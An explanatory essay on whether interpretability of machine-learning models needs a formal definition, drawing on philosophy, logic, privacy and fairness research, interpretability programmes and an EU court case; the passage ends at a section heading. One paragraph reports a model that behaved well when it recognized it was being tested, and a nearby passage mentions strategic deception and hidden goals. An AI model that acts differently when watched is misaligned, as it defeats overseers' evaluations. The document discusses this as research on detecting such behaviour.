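# Is a formal criterion for interpretability needed, and can one be defined for high-dimensional learned models?

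## What is a formal criterion of interpretability?

In machine learning, a programmer makes a program that predicts by fitting it to examples instead of writing out every rule by hand. Some of the resulting programs are short enough to read in full. Others consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why a given input leads to a given output. Researchers tend to call the readable programs interpretable and the others black boxes. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of the philosophical literature, describes interpretability as, "very roughly", the degree to which people understand such a program. A formal criterion of interpretability is a definition precise enough that someone can prove or measure whether a program meets it, or how far.

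### Algorithm, model, prediction

The word "interpretable" may describe any of three things, and one can be interpretable when another is not. A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that fits a program to data. The *model* is the function that the procedure produces. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function f(x; θ) that turns an input x into a prediction, where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers set during training. A *prediction* is the model's output for one input. Beisbart and Räz point out that in older, rule-based software, the programmer determines the predictions directly. In machine learning, the programmer specifies only how the algorithm learns, so even the programmer has to study the model to find out what it computes.

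Suppose a bank decides on loans with a decision list, a series of if-then rules applied in order until one triggers (*Learning Fair Rule Lists*, 2019). The bank's list might be: if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse; otherwise, if repayments would take less than a fifth of income, approve; otherwise, if the applicant owns a home, approve; otherwise, refuse. Real lists can be this short. The appendix of *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) shows several that were learned from data on criminal re-offending by CORELS, an algorithm that seeks the list with the best balance of accuracy and brevity. With a length penalty of 0.02, the list has a single rule, which predicts re-offending within two years for anyone with more than three prior offences. With a penalty of 0.005, the lists have three or four rules.

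A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is at the other extreme. It takes text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It does this with a neural network, which has many layers of simple units that each add up weighted numbers from the layer before. The weights are the parameters, and a large model has billions of them. An *activation* is the list of numbers the network holds at one point in its computation on one input. Models with this many inputs, parameters or internal values are *high-dimensional*.

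A learning algorithm, the model it produces, and a single prediction can differ in how easy they are to understand. CORELS is an intricate search procedure, but it produces a list of rules short enough to fit on an index card. Gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm for neural networks, is simple to describe. It repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, but the resulting network has far too many parameters for a person to read. A single prediction can be easy to explain even when the whole model is long. If a bank refuses an applicant under the first rule in a list, the applicant needs only that rule to understand the refusal, even if a thousand more rules follow it.

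In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked whether "interpretability" applied to features, parameters, models or training algorithms, and complained that few papers define it precisely. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) instead distinguishes between an algorithm, its realization in code, and a run of that code on particular hardware and data. From here on, interpretability refers to a property of the model, unless a source applies the term to something else.

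### Lipton's taxonomy

Lipton sorted existing uses of "interpretability" into two categories. *Transparency* concerns how the model works. *Post-hoc* explanations, produced after training, give useful information about the model but may not show how it works.

For the model as a whole, transparency means *simulatability*, which is a person's ability to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this for the bank's list, but not for a language model, which needs billions of multiplications to produce a single word. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton concludes that rule lists, decision trees and linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) are not interpretable by nature, since a big enough one is too much for anyone to follow, and a compact neural network may be easier. "Reasonable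 time" is subjective, though Lipton thinks human cognition is so limited that disagreement about it can span only several orders of magnitude. A decision tree can also be huge while every path through its yes-or-no questions is short. Because each case follows only one path, a person could work out any single prediction quickly without ever understanding the whole tree.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation, as the input "missed a payment in the past year" does. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs doesn't qualify, even if it is short. Weights that look self-explanatory can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

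*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the learning algorithm. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new datasets. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training procedures worked well for reasons theory had not explained.

Post-hoc explanations can be verbal justifications, pictures that highlight the pixels to which an image classifier is most sensitive, simple models that imitate a complicated one near a single input, or lists of similar past cases. One can make them for any model without reducing its accuracy, but they are not guaranteed to be *faithful*, meaning that they match what the model computes. Lipton describes a system in which one model played a game and a second model put its strategy into words. The developers had trained the second model to reproduce what human players said about their own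 play, so its sentences could be plausible and still misdescribe the game-playing model. Lipton adds that people are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, if at all, because the reasons they give may not describe the process that produced their decisions.

Whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, as is often claimed, depends on which of these senses is meant. Linear models do better on algorithmic transparency, but they stop being simulatable when they have thousands of inputs, and stop being decomposable when engineers have reworked the inputs beyond recognition.

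### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

The terminology is still not settled. Gambhir and colleagues report that physicists often use "interpretability", "explainability", "transparency" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. They propose that interpretability should concern a model's structure, and that explainability should concern the model's connection with existing knowledge of the field. On this view, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. Explainability requires some interpretability, because one has to understand at least part of a model's structure before connecting it with any physics.

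Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that neural networks are already explainable on any of four standard accounts of scientific explanation. For instance, one can derive an output from the input, the weights and the rules of the network, however long the derivation is. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, to a degree that varies from person to person, but it remains an explanation. Interpreting an explanation means turning it into a more understandable one. On this view, a language model is explainable before anybody has interpreted it, which Gambhir and colleagues rule out. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction between explanation and interpretation rather stipulative, since computer scientists who strive for explainability evidently do not think they already have it. They would rather treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as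 synonyms.

The choice of terms matters little as long as it stays consistent. Here, *interpretable* describes a model, usually in relation to a *user*, the person, or formal stand-in for a person, who is supposed to understand it. An *explanation* is something somebody offers about a model or a prediction, such as a sentence, a picture or a smaller model. "Explainable" appears only where a source uses it.

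### The forms a criterion can take

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) observes that most works define interpretability informally. Typical definitions say that a human can understand the system's operations, or can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Two people can apply such a definition to the same model and disagree without either having made a mistake. A criterion such as "the list has at most four rules" is formal, because anyone can check it by counting. It may still be a bad criterion, because four rules about anonymous inputs would satisfy it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question what formal conditions make a model interpretable, and the proposed criteria differ even in their general form.

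Some criteria give a yes or a no, as the four-rule test does. Others give a degree, such as the share of applications for which a loan officer correctly predicts the list's decision. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) uses one definition for both: a model is completely interpretable to a user if it agrees with the user's own reasoning on every possible input, and partially interpretable if it agrees on some. A yes-or-no criterion would almost certainly give a no for any model the size of a language model, so it would not separate a model that researchers understand fairly well from one they do not understand at all.

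A criterion can also be absolute or relative to a user. Gambhir and colleagues liken interpretability to description length, roughly the size of the shortest program that reproduces the model. This length does not depend on who reads the model. Under a relative criterion, the same list may be interpretable to a loan officer but opaque to an applicant who does not know the term "debt ratio". Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds the same ambiguity in the term "transparency", which may refer to a property of the system or to the situation of the people who deal with it.

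A relative criterion can still be precise. The 2026 paper by Barbiero and colleagues separates the choice of premises, which state what a given kind of user requires, from the question of whether a model meets them. The choice is a judgement and may vary. Once the premises are fixed, how far a model complies with them is a mathematical fact that can be established without a user study. Similarly, different postulates in geometry yield different geometries, each of them exact. Whether the premises describe any actual loan officer remains an empirical question, which cannot be settled within the formalism.

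Some criteria, such as the four-rule test, apply to a model, while others, such as faithfulness, apply to an explanation of it. A faithful explanation of a language model doesn't make the model any less complicated. Beisbart and Räz cite an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that every explanation of such a model must be wrong somewhere, because one that was right in all respects would duplicate the original. If so, a criterion for explanations has to specify how much error is acceptable and where. The bank's list avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

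### Interpretability in mathematical logic

In logic, interpretability is a relation between theories, which Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson defined exactly in *Undecidable Theories* (1953). A *theory* here is a set of axioms in a formal language, and its theorems are the sentences that follow from the axioms. Theory T is interpretable in theory S if one can translate T's language into S's so that S proves the translation of every theorem of T.

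Enayat's tutorial *Interpretations and Mathematical Logic* describes the parts of a translation τ. A formula δ in the language of S picks out the objects that will stand in for T's objects, and τ assigns each basic predicate of T a formula of S. The rest of the translation is mechanical. It leaves "and", "or" and "not" unchanged and turns "for every x, φ" into "for every x, if δ(x), then τ(φ)". The condition is that if T ⊢ φ, then S ⊢ τ(φ), where ⊢ means "proves".

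For example, one can translate statements about complex numbers into statements about real numbers by replacing each complex number with a pair of reals. The sum of (a, b) and (c, d) is (a + c, b + d), and their product is (ac − bd, ad + bc). "Some number has the square −1" is true of the complex numbers but false of the reals. Its translation says that there are reals a and b with a² − b² = −1 and 2ab = 0, which is true, since a = 0 and b = 1 satisfy both equations. But Enayat notes that the theory of the real numbers has no interpretation in the theory of the complex numbers.

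This criterion works well because anyone can check a proposed translation by checking only the axioms, and logicians can prove when no translation exists. The relation also lets them infer facts about one theory from facts about the other. If S is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, so is T. A theory is *essentially undecidable* if no mechanical procedure can sort theorems from non-theorems, either for that theory or for any consistent extension of it in the same language. If T is essentially undecidable, so is every consistent S that interprets T. This result comes from the 1953 book, and *Weak essentially undecidable theories of hereditarily finite multisets* (2026) restates it as a working tool. Logicians also use the relation to compare theories by strength, as *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) describes.

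The relation preserves less than its name suggests. The translation carries provable sentences to provable sentences, but the translated sentences need not mean what the originals meant. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, interprets the theory formed by adding to it the statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Enayat credits this result to Solomon Feferman, and logicians do not take it as evidence against arithmetic. Even within logic, the idea of interpretation is hard to pin down and may not be a single idea, according to *Interpretations*, a web page of teaching notes from the University of Birmingham.

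Machine learning cannot use the relation unchanged, because a trained model is not a list of axioms and has no theorems. One could write the model's function out as statements of the form "for this input, this output", but pictures of only 100 black-or-white pixels would require 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 10³⁰. The model also has no vocabulary to translate. Unlike the predicates of T, the numbers in a language model's activations have no names, and much of the work of interpreting them is finding out which combinations correspond to anything.

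A person is not a formal theory. People disagree about which things a word applies to, and they hold beliefs that contradict one another. In logic, a theory with a single contradiction proves every sentence, so every theory is interpretable in it. If people were theories, anyone with one inconsistent belief would understand everything. The relation also ignores effort, so a million-page translation counts as much as a short one, whereas Lipton's reader had to finish in reasonable time.

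Researchers have proposed fixes for both mismatches. In 2025 Barbiero and colleagues replaced theories with functions and provability with agreement between outputs, and they regard the result as a special case of the 1953 definition. The 2026 paper replaces the person with a "bounded formal user", which has a fixed vocabulary, a rule that scores how well each word applies to an object, and a limit on computation. A proof about such a user applies to people only to the extent that they resemble it.

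## Is a formal criterion needed?

Replacing a person with a formal stand-in takes much mathematics, and researchers disagree about whether it is needed. Some think that claims about interpretability mean little without a definition. Others would drop the word "interpretability", or would judge methods only by how well they work on practical tasks. European courts already have to decide, without a formal criterion, whether a company has explained an automated decision well enough.

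### The case for a definition

Lipton framed the complaint about missing definitions as a dilemma. Either everybody agreed on a definition of interpretability that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it might be only "quasi-scientific". Lipton found that authors wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, so a tacit agreement seemed unlikely. The argument also assumes that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. While the term is undefined, no experiment can show which of two researchers is wrong about whether a model is interpretable.

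This is a good reason for authors to say what they mean, but not yet a reason for the whole field to adopt a single definition or a mathematical one. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, urged researchers to decide which meanings of "interpretable" matter. A linear model can be simple and still not show what its predictions depend on in the world, whereas a human decision-maker is not simple but can more or less explain what their decisions depend on. Lipton also complained that researchers kept invoking the demands of doctors and other users but had seldom asked them what they wanted.

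In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that for the field to move forward, interpretability researchers should formalize their notions of interpretability and back them with evidence. They drew an analogy with fairness and privacy, where rigorous work flourished after researchers formalized their criteria. Interpretability research, they wrote, still relied on a feeling that "you'll know it when you see it".

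The privacy case shows what a definition can do. Under *differential privacy*, the standard formal definition, a randomized procedure M that publishes results from a database is private to degree ε if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results and every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. When ε is small, the published results barely depend on whether any particular person is in the data. With this in hand, researchers could prove that a procedure was private and calculate how much accuracy the privacy cost. In fairness research, one of the best-known definitions is *equal opportunity*. For the bank, it requires that among applicants who would repay, the same share gets a loan in every group:

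Pr(approve | would repay, group A) = Pr(approve | would repay, group B).

Both conditions concern only data, outputs and probabilities, whereas most accounts of interpretability also mention a person who has to understand something, so the success may not carry over. Doshi-Velez and Kim recognized this difficulty and would trust a formal stand-in for interpretability only after experiments with people had validated it.

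Formalization can also mislead. In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that formal trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and between accuracy and interpretability, do not directly show that the underlying values conflict, though researchers and policy-makers often read them that way. Suppose someone proved that any four-rule list for the bank's data must be two percentage points less accurate than the best neural network. The proof would not show that the bank has to choose between accuracy and understanding, because a four-rule limit may be a poor measure of understanding.

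The analogy with fairness still holds in one respect. Fairness researchers never agreed on a single definition, but they formalized several and proved that some of them cannot all be satisfied at once except in special cases. That proof required formal definitions, but not a universal one.

Barbiero and colleagues made the strongest claim in 2025, when they called research on interpretable models "ill-posed". They argued that the field has no agreed formal definition and that the informal ones do not provide principles for building models. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* adds that existing work offers no formal way to verify that a model is interpretable, and presents its own framework partly as a way to check compliance with safety standards and regulations. The reasoning is that a problem is well-posed only if one can tell whether a proposed solution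 works. Without a formal definition, if a regulator ordered the bank to use an interpretable model, neither side could show that the bank had complied.

Yet both papers open by reporting that interpretable models now perform about as well as powerful black boxes, and that people increasingly use them to diagnose errors, ensure fairness and comply with the law. Researchers achieved this without a formal definition of interpretability, so "ill-posed" is too strong a description of the field, even if a definition might have sped up the work.

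The regulator's problem is more serious, but a definition alone won't solve it, because a formal criterion may be impossible to check. Both papers rely partly on agreement between the model and the user's reasoning, and both concede that checking this input by input is infeasible because the number of cases grows exponentially. To make the check feasible, they have to add assumptions about the model, which the regulator would then have to verify.

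### Can anyone formalize an aid to the unformalized?

Doshi-Velez and Kim also made an argument that their opponents can use. They wrote that not every system needs to be interpretable. A machine that sorts letters by postal code does not, because the task is well understood and mistakes are tolerable. Interpretability is needed when people cannot fully write down what they want. For instance, a hospital may train a system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Lipton similarly wrote that interpretations serve objectives "we deem important but struggle to model formally", such as the ethics and legality of hiring decisions.

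If people turn to interpretability only where formalization has failed, a sceptic could conclude that a formal criterion of interpretability defeats its own purpose.

The conclusion does not follow, because an aid can be defined formally even if the goal it serves cannot. An optician can specify exactly how fine a detail a microscope resolves without listing what biologists will see through it. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. In the data they did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the care that kept them alive. The criterion "every input has one weight, which a doctor can read" is formal and does not mention asthma, but a doctor reading the weights of a model that met it could still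 notice that the weight for asthma had the wrong sign.

Some criteria fix the user's vocabulary in advance, so they can still miss errors that fall outside it. If the doctor's list of terms had left out asthma, a model might have passed the test with its worst mistake undetected.

### The case for dropping the word

The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a more radical conclusion than Lipton from the same confusion. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. To show that a technical feature, such as a short list of rules, makes a model interpretable, we would have to compare the feature with the meaning of the word, and without a precise meaning there is nothing definite to compare it with.

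The objection that the word is vague would also have applied to "computable" in 1935. In 1936 Alan Turing defined it exactly, using a simple imaginary machine. His definition won acceptance largely because other definitions, built on different ideas, picked out exactly the same functions. It mostly replaced the word's old meaning with a more useful one, rather than uncovering a hidden meaning. So vagueness does not rule out a formal criterion, but proposals for interpretability have not converged in this way. A limit of four rules, a reader's ability to work through the calculation, and the length of the shortest equivalent program can all rank the same models differently. Whoever proposes a criterion has to show that it is useful, since agreement with the ordinary meaning proves little.

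Krishnan's other argument would apply even if somebody found a good definition. As Beisbart and Räz report it, people want interpretability as a means to other ends: to justify relying on a model, to deal with bias, or to combine the model's output with human judgement. We can describe each of these aims without mentioning interpretability, so we should pursue them without it. For example, a bank worried about discrimination can compare refusal rates among equally creditworthy applicants from different groups and, if the rates differ, collect more data on the group that the model gets wrong. It can do both without interpreting the model. Krishnan thinks that people who focus on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem and so overlook others.

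Beisbart and Räz think this conclusion is "too quick". One of their two replies is that interpretability may be valuable in itself, through its connection with understanding. They weaken this reply by noting that people seek to understand only what they find worth studying, and hardly anyone finds a credit-scoring model fascinating. They also discuss the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that scientists can learn about melanoma from an opaque model, provided they have good evidence of how the model relates to the disease.

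Beisbart and Räz's other reply is better. They suggest that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money, which a person can want without having decided what to buy. The pneumonia model illustrates this, because a hospital that pursued its aims directly would have tested only for the errors that somebody had thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim make the same point about safety when they say that no one can list all the situations in which a system might fail at a complex task. The comparison with money also helps those who want a formal criterion, perhaps more than Beisbart and Räz intended, since money works as an all-purpose means partly because everyone can count it.

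AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) applies reasoning like Krishnan's to AI safety. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, and the commentary argues that a one-paragraph explanation of them would probably omit the unusual cases where the danger often lies. It recommends that developers set safety objectives, then assess and engineer compliance directly by working with broad patterns in a model's activations. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers this kind of scepticism by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is somewhat encouraging, but people built only the learning procedure and did not choose what the trained network computes.

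### Universal definitions and particular purposes

Kevin Murphy wrote in his 2023 machine learning textbook that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will, according to Barbiero and colleagues, who quote him and disagree. The history of philosophy offers some support for his view. In *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, Kim (2021) lists attempts to find the one best account of explanation. Carl Hempel treated explanation as deduction from laws, Wesley Salmon treated it first as statistical relevance and later as causal mechanism, and others treated it as unification. Pragmatic theories, in which context matters, came next. Kim, who had called for formalization four years earlier, doubted that anyone would find a single best account that leaves context out.

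All this counts against a definition that ignores context, but a definition can take context as an input. Doctors, for example, can use an exact formula to calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight, even though no single dose is safe for everybody. In the same way, "interpretable to user u for purpose p" could have an exact meaning once someone specifies u and p. Barbiero and colleagues already define interpretability relative to a user. They and Murphy's textbook can both be right if "universal" means "the same for everyone".

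Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, emphasize purpose instead. Their list of what must be in place before a computed number can support a scientific claim or a decision includes the question, the assumptions, a way of validating the result, a loss function that measures how serious errors are, and an arrangement for who is accountable. The list does not include interpretability, which they hold is not a universal condition for supporting a prediction. Its importance depends on the question, the intended use and what happens if the prediction is wrong. A weather service can rely on a forecast that it has tested against thousands of past days, while someone refused by a bank may need to see the basis of the decision to challenge it.

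This argument is persuasive about when interpretability matters, but it leaves open what interpretability is. A property such as waterproofing can have an exact definition and still be needed only sometimes. Sosa and Betancourt's account even adds a reason to define interpretability. They say it may enter through the validation criterion, the loss function or the rules of accountability, and they score a procedure by its risk, the expected value of the loss L over the data it might receive. L has to return a number, so anyone who wants it to penalize opaque models must first decide how to measure opacity.

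### Judging methods by what they achieve

One could also leave the definition open and ask whether a method helps. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025 by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, takes this position. The team had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks completely but now considers that goal far out of reach. It proposes to measure progress toward a larger goal by *proxy tasks*, which are concrete tasks with objective results. In one such task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. The team is not interested in whether this still counts as mechanistic interpretability, writing that "semantics are unimportant here."

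The team came to this view after working with a formal criterion. For much of 2024, it studied *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The team hoped each entry would correspond to something a person could name. It scored its designs by how few entries each used and how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. Some new designs improved the scores, but the team could not tell how useful a smaller error was unless the error was zero.

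The researchers learned more from trying the method on tasks. They had expected classifiers built from a few dictionary entries to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly did not. The method also did poorly at making models unlearn things. It was useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model of whether it has facts about a given person or thing. So researchers can make steady progress on a fully formal criterion without learning much about whether their method is useful. That counts heavily against this pair of scores, and any other proposed pair could have the same problem.

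The team's favourite example involves Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions) unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to get a list of numbers associated with recognizing a test. When they subtracted these numbers from the activations during testing, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model. The 8% figure deserves some caution because, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, it is hard to show that such an intervention removes the model's awareness of being tested and doesn't just disturb the model in some other way.

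This case complicates Krishnan's advice. Anthropic had pursued its aim directly by measuring bad behaviour, but the measurement was wrong, and it took work on the model's internals to expose the error. But that work did not require a definition of interpretability, and it is presumably consistent with the argument in AI Frontiers, since it used a broad pattern of activations and did not explain the network part by part.

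The team itself points out that people who optimize hard for a proxy task tend to exploit its quirks. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and miss every strategic deception. A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, raises a different objection. Methods that look inside a model take a lot of resources, and the pragmatic approach compares them with less demanding methods that don't look inside. The methods that survive are those that did best on the task, whether or not they produced any understanding.

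In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the older goal of understanding networks fully. Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, compares the pragmatic approach to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs. The fix may fail at any time, and the programmer won't know why. This matters because future AI systems will probably differ greatly from present ones. Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can measure progress toward it anyway. For example, they can replace a model's activations with values predicted from a verbal explanation and see whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that researchers pursuing this goal can devise, so for now they use weaker ones.

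A commenter on Gao's post thought the goal unattainable, because even a correct answer to one question about a network holds only if no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it. That is a reason to doubt that full understanding is possible, but the tests can still rank two partial explanations. Gao and the DeepMind team disagree about the goal but agree that research can go ahead without a definition. Both have replaced the definition with something measurable rather than settle for "you'll know it when you see it".

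### What European law demands

A judge deciding a case cannot put off defining a term the way a researcher can. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that, according to a Vienna court, showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment's finding.

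The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert's list was close to a formal criterion. It included her data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also required a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

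In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard. It held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from providing this explanation. The Court held that the explanation's purpose is to enable people to express their view of a decision and contest it. It suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

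The judgment sets two requirements that need different kinds of test. An explanation must be faithful, meaning that it describes what the company actually did, and it must be intelligible to the person who receives it. The full formula is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it fails the second requirement.

The faithfulness of a what-if explanation can be tested exactly. Let f be the model and x the applicant's data, with f(x) = refuse. The explanation consists of altered data x′ and the claim that f(x′) = approve. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on x and x′, however many rules or parameters it has. This partly answers Lipton's 2016 question of how anyone could prove a legally required explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". The applicant will not usually have access to the model, but the Court also ruled that a company which pleads trade secrets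 must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. The authority or court could have an expert run the check.

Intelligibility has no formal test. For a model with thousands of inputs, a vast number of changes would reverse the decision, and the company can choose which one to report. "You would have been approved if you were ten years older" may be true, but it gives the applicant little to contest. A rule could require the company to report the smallest change, but then somebody has to decide whether a year of age is a smaller change than €1,000 of income, which is a judgement about people's lives that can't be made by mathematics alone.

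So a court can enforce a duty of intelligibility without a formal test, as courts enforce duties of reasonable care, but enforcement can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it held that the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. The Court of Justice was asked in 2022 what "enough" meant, and it answered in February 2025. The dispute over trade secrets and a pause for a related case caused some of the delay. But much of the argument was about what would count as compliance, which a clearer standard might have settled sooner.

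### Comparing methods, certifying systems, guiding design

Whether a formal criterion is needed depends on its purpose. Researchers need a common scale to compare methods. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one would compare a model that uses few inputs with a model that uses few *prototypes*, typical past cases against which it matches new ones. Counting inputs and prototypes does not help, because five inputs and five prototypes are not equally easy to grasp. Researchers could instead test both models on a shared task, such as giving them to loan officers and counting the errors the officers catch. Krishnan's argument is strongest here, since a comparison by results can include methods that involve no interpretation. Lipton's charge also applies, but an author can answer it by stating which result the method is supposed to improve.

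Certification is harder to do informally. A certifier has to give a yes or no about a whole model, including its behaviour on inputs nobody has seen, and the developer has an interest in the answer. The Austrian case concerned one decision about one person. A court can examine such decisions as they arise, but it can't examine every decision a model might make. A published task can't replace a formal criterion either, because a developer can train a model to pass it. Barbiero and colleagues' argument about compliance is therefore strongest for certification, but the exponential amount of computation needed for checking is also the biggest problem there. Before attempting such a check, a regulator should ask Sosa and Betancourt's question, whether this use of this model requires interpretability at all.

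A formal definition can narrow the options for designers, who have to know what to aim for before the model exists. The 2026 symmetries paper, for instance, uses its definition to rule out the common practice of scoring each pixel or other raw input by its influence on the output, because this leaves the user with as many items to check as before. Murphy's objection hardly matters to designers, who can settle on a user and a purpose at the start. But designers can also make a lot of progress with an informal idea. Gao's team trained language models in which few of the internal connections are active, on the hunch that sparser networks would be easier to read. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, components with 64 channels each, to explain one simple behaviour of an ordinary language model. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours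 of roughly similar complexity. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gao's team built new models to be readable, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao also accepts that the technique cannot scale to the most advanced models.

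## Can simplicity be the criterion for high-dimensional models?

The hunch behind the sparse networks from Gao's team suggests the criterion that a model is interpretable if it is simple enough. Anyone could check this by inspecting the model, without recruiting users such as loan officers or settling what understanding is. But "simple" can be defined exactly in several ways. The same models rank differently by different definitions, and most of the definitions become less useful once a model has thousands of inputs.

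### Size and sparsity

The most direct measure is a count of parts. For a rule list, one counts the rules, and for a decision tree the leaves, which are the endpoints where it gives a prediction. For a linear model

f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

one usually counts the weights that are not zero. The model is *sparse* if there are few of them. Learning algorithms can aim for low counts. CORELS does this for rules, and a popular method called the lasso does it for weights, by adding a penalty for their total size that drives many of them to exactly zero.

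Counts of a model's parts are exact and quick to check, but they depend on how the model is written. The function "approve if at least 50 of these 100 conditions hold" fits on one line as a weighted sum, with every weight equal to 1. As a decision tree, it needs at least 10²⁹ leaves, because each set of 50 conditions needs its own leaf. Under a limit of 200 parts, the sum would qualify but the tree would not, although both give every applicant the same answer. Counting also assumes that people cope better with fewer parts, which only experiments can establish.

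### What makes linear models and trees readable

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, looked for a better criterion than a count by asking why the standard examples are readable. He considered only the function that a trained model computes, not how training produced it or whether it describes the world accurately.

Linear models, in his account, are readable because of their formula. Each weight gives the effect of one input, the effects add up without interacting, and a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. A loan officer who learns that €1,000 more income adds two points to one applicant's score knows that it adds two points to everybody's. A tree's prediction is constant within a region and can jump at the border, so the reader cannot infer its behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another. The reader can instead see how a few yes-or-no questions divide the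 applicants into groups. The two kinds of model have very little mathematics in common, since a small tree need not be linear, continuous or even monotone (always rising or always falling as an input grows). The only functions that both can represent are constants, which give everybody the same prediction.

Räz then turned to two richer classes. A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, replaces the weights with curves:

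f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The inputs still do not interact, so one can plot and read each curve separately. The other class, *multivariate adaptive regression splines* (MARS), builds a function from pieces such as max(0, x₁ − t), which is flat up to a threshold t and then rises. It multiplies pieces for different inputs to represent interactions. One can regroup the terms into those with a single input and those with a pair, and plot both groups. Neither class is simpler overall, because GAMs permit complicated curves but no interactions, while MARS permits interactions but only simple pieces. Pruning a MARS model also involves balancing two kinds of simplicity, fewer variables and fewer splits, and Räz notes that there is no theory of how to weigh them.

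Räz draws four dimensions from these cases. Interpretability falls as the number of inputs grows, as the model gets larger, as the effect of a single input becomes less linear, and as the inputs interact more. These dimensions do not combine into one score. Interactions alone are not a sufficient measure either, even though people cannot easily plot functions of many inputs, because a small tree may combine five inputs along one path and still be easy to follow. Räz concludes, against Lipton and Krishnan, that interpretability is varied but not ill-defined. Mathematical proofs also differ in method from theorem to theorem, yet it is usually clear whether a given proof works.

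This is a good answer for one small model at a time, but as a criterion it gives only a partial ranking, which puts one model above another if it does at least as well on all four dimensions. Räz places deep neural networks at the bad end of every dimension. That ranks them below small trees, as expected, but hardly helps to compare two networks.

### What changes with thousands of inputs

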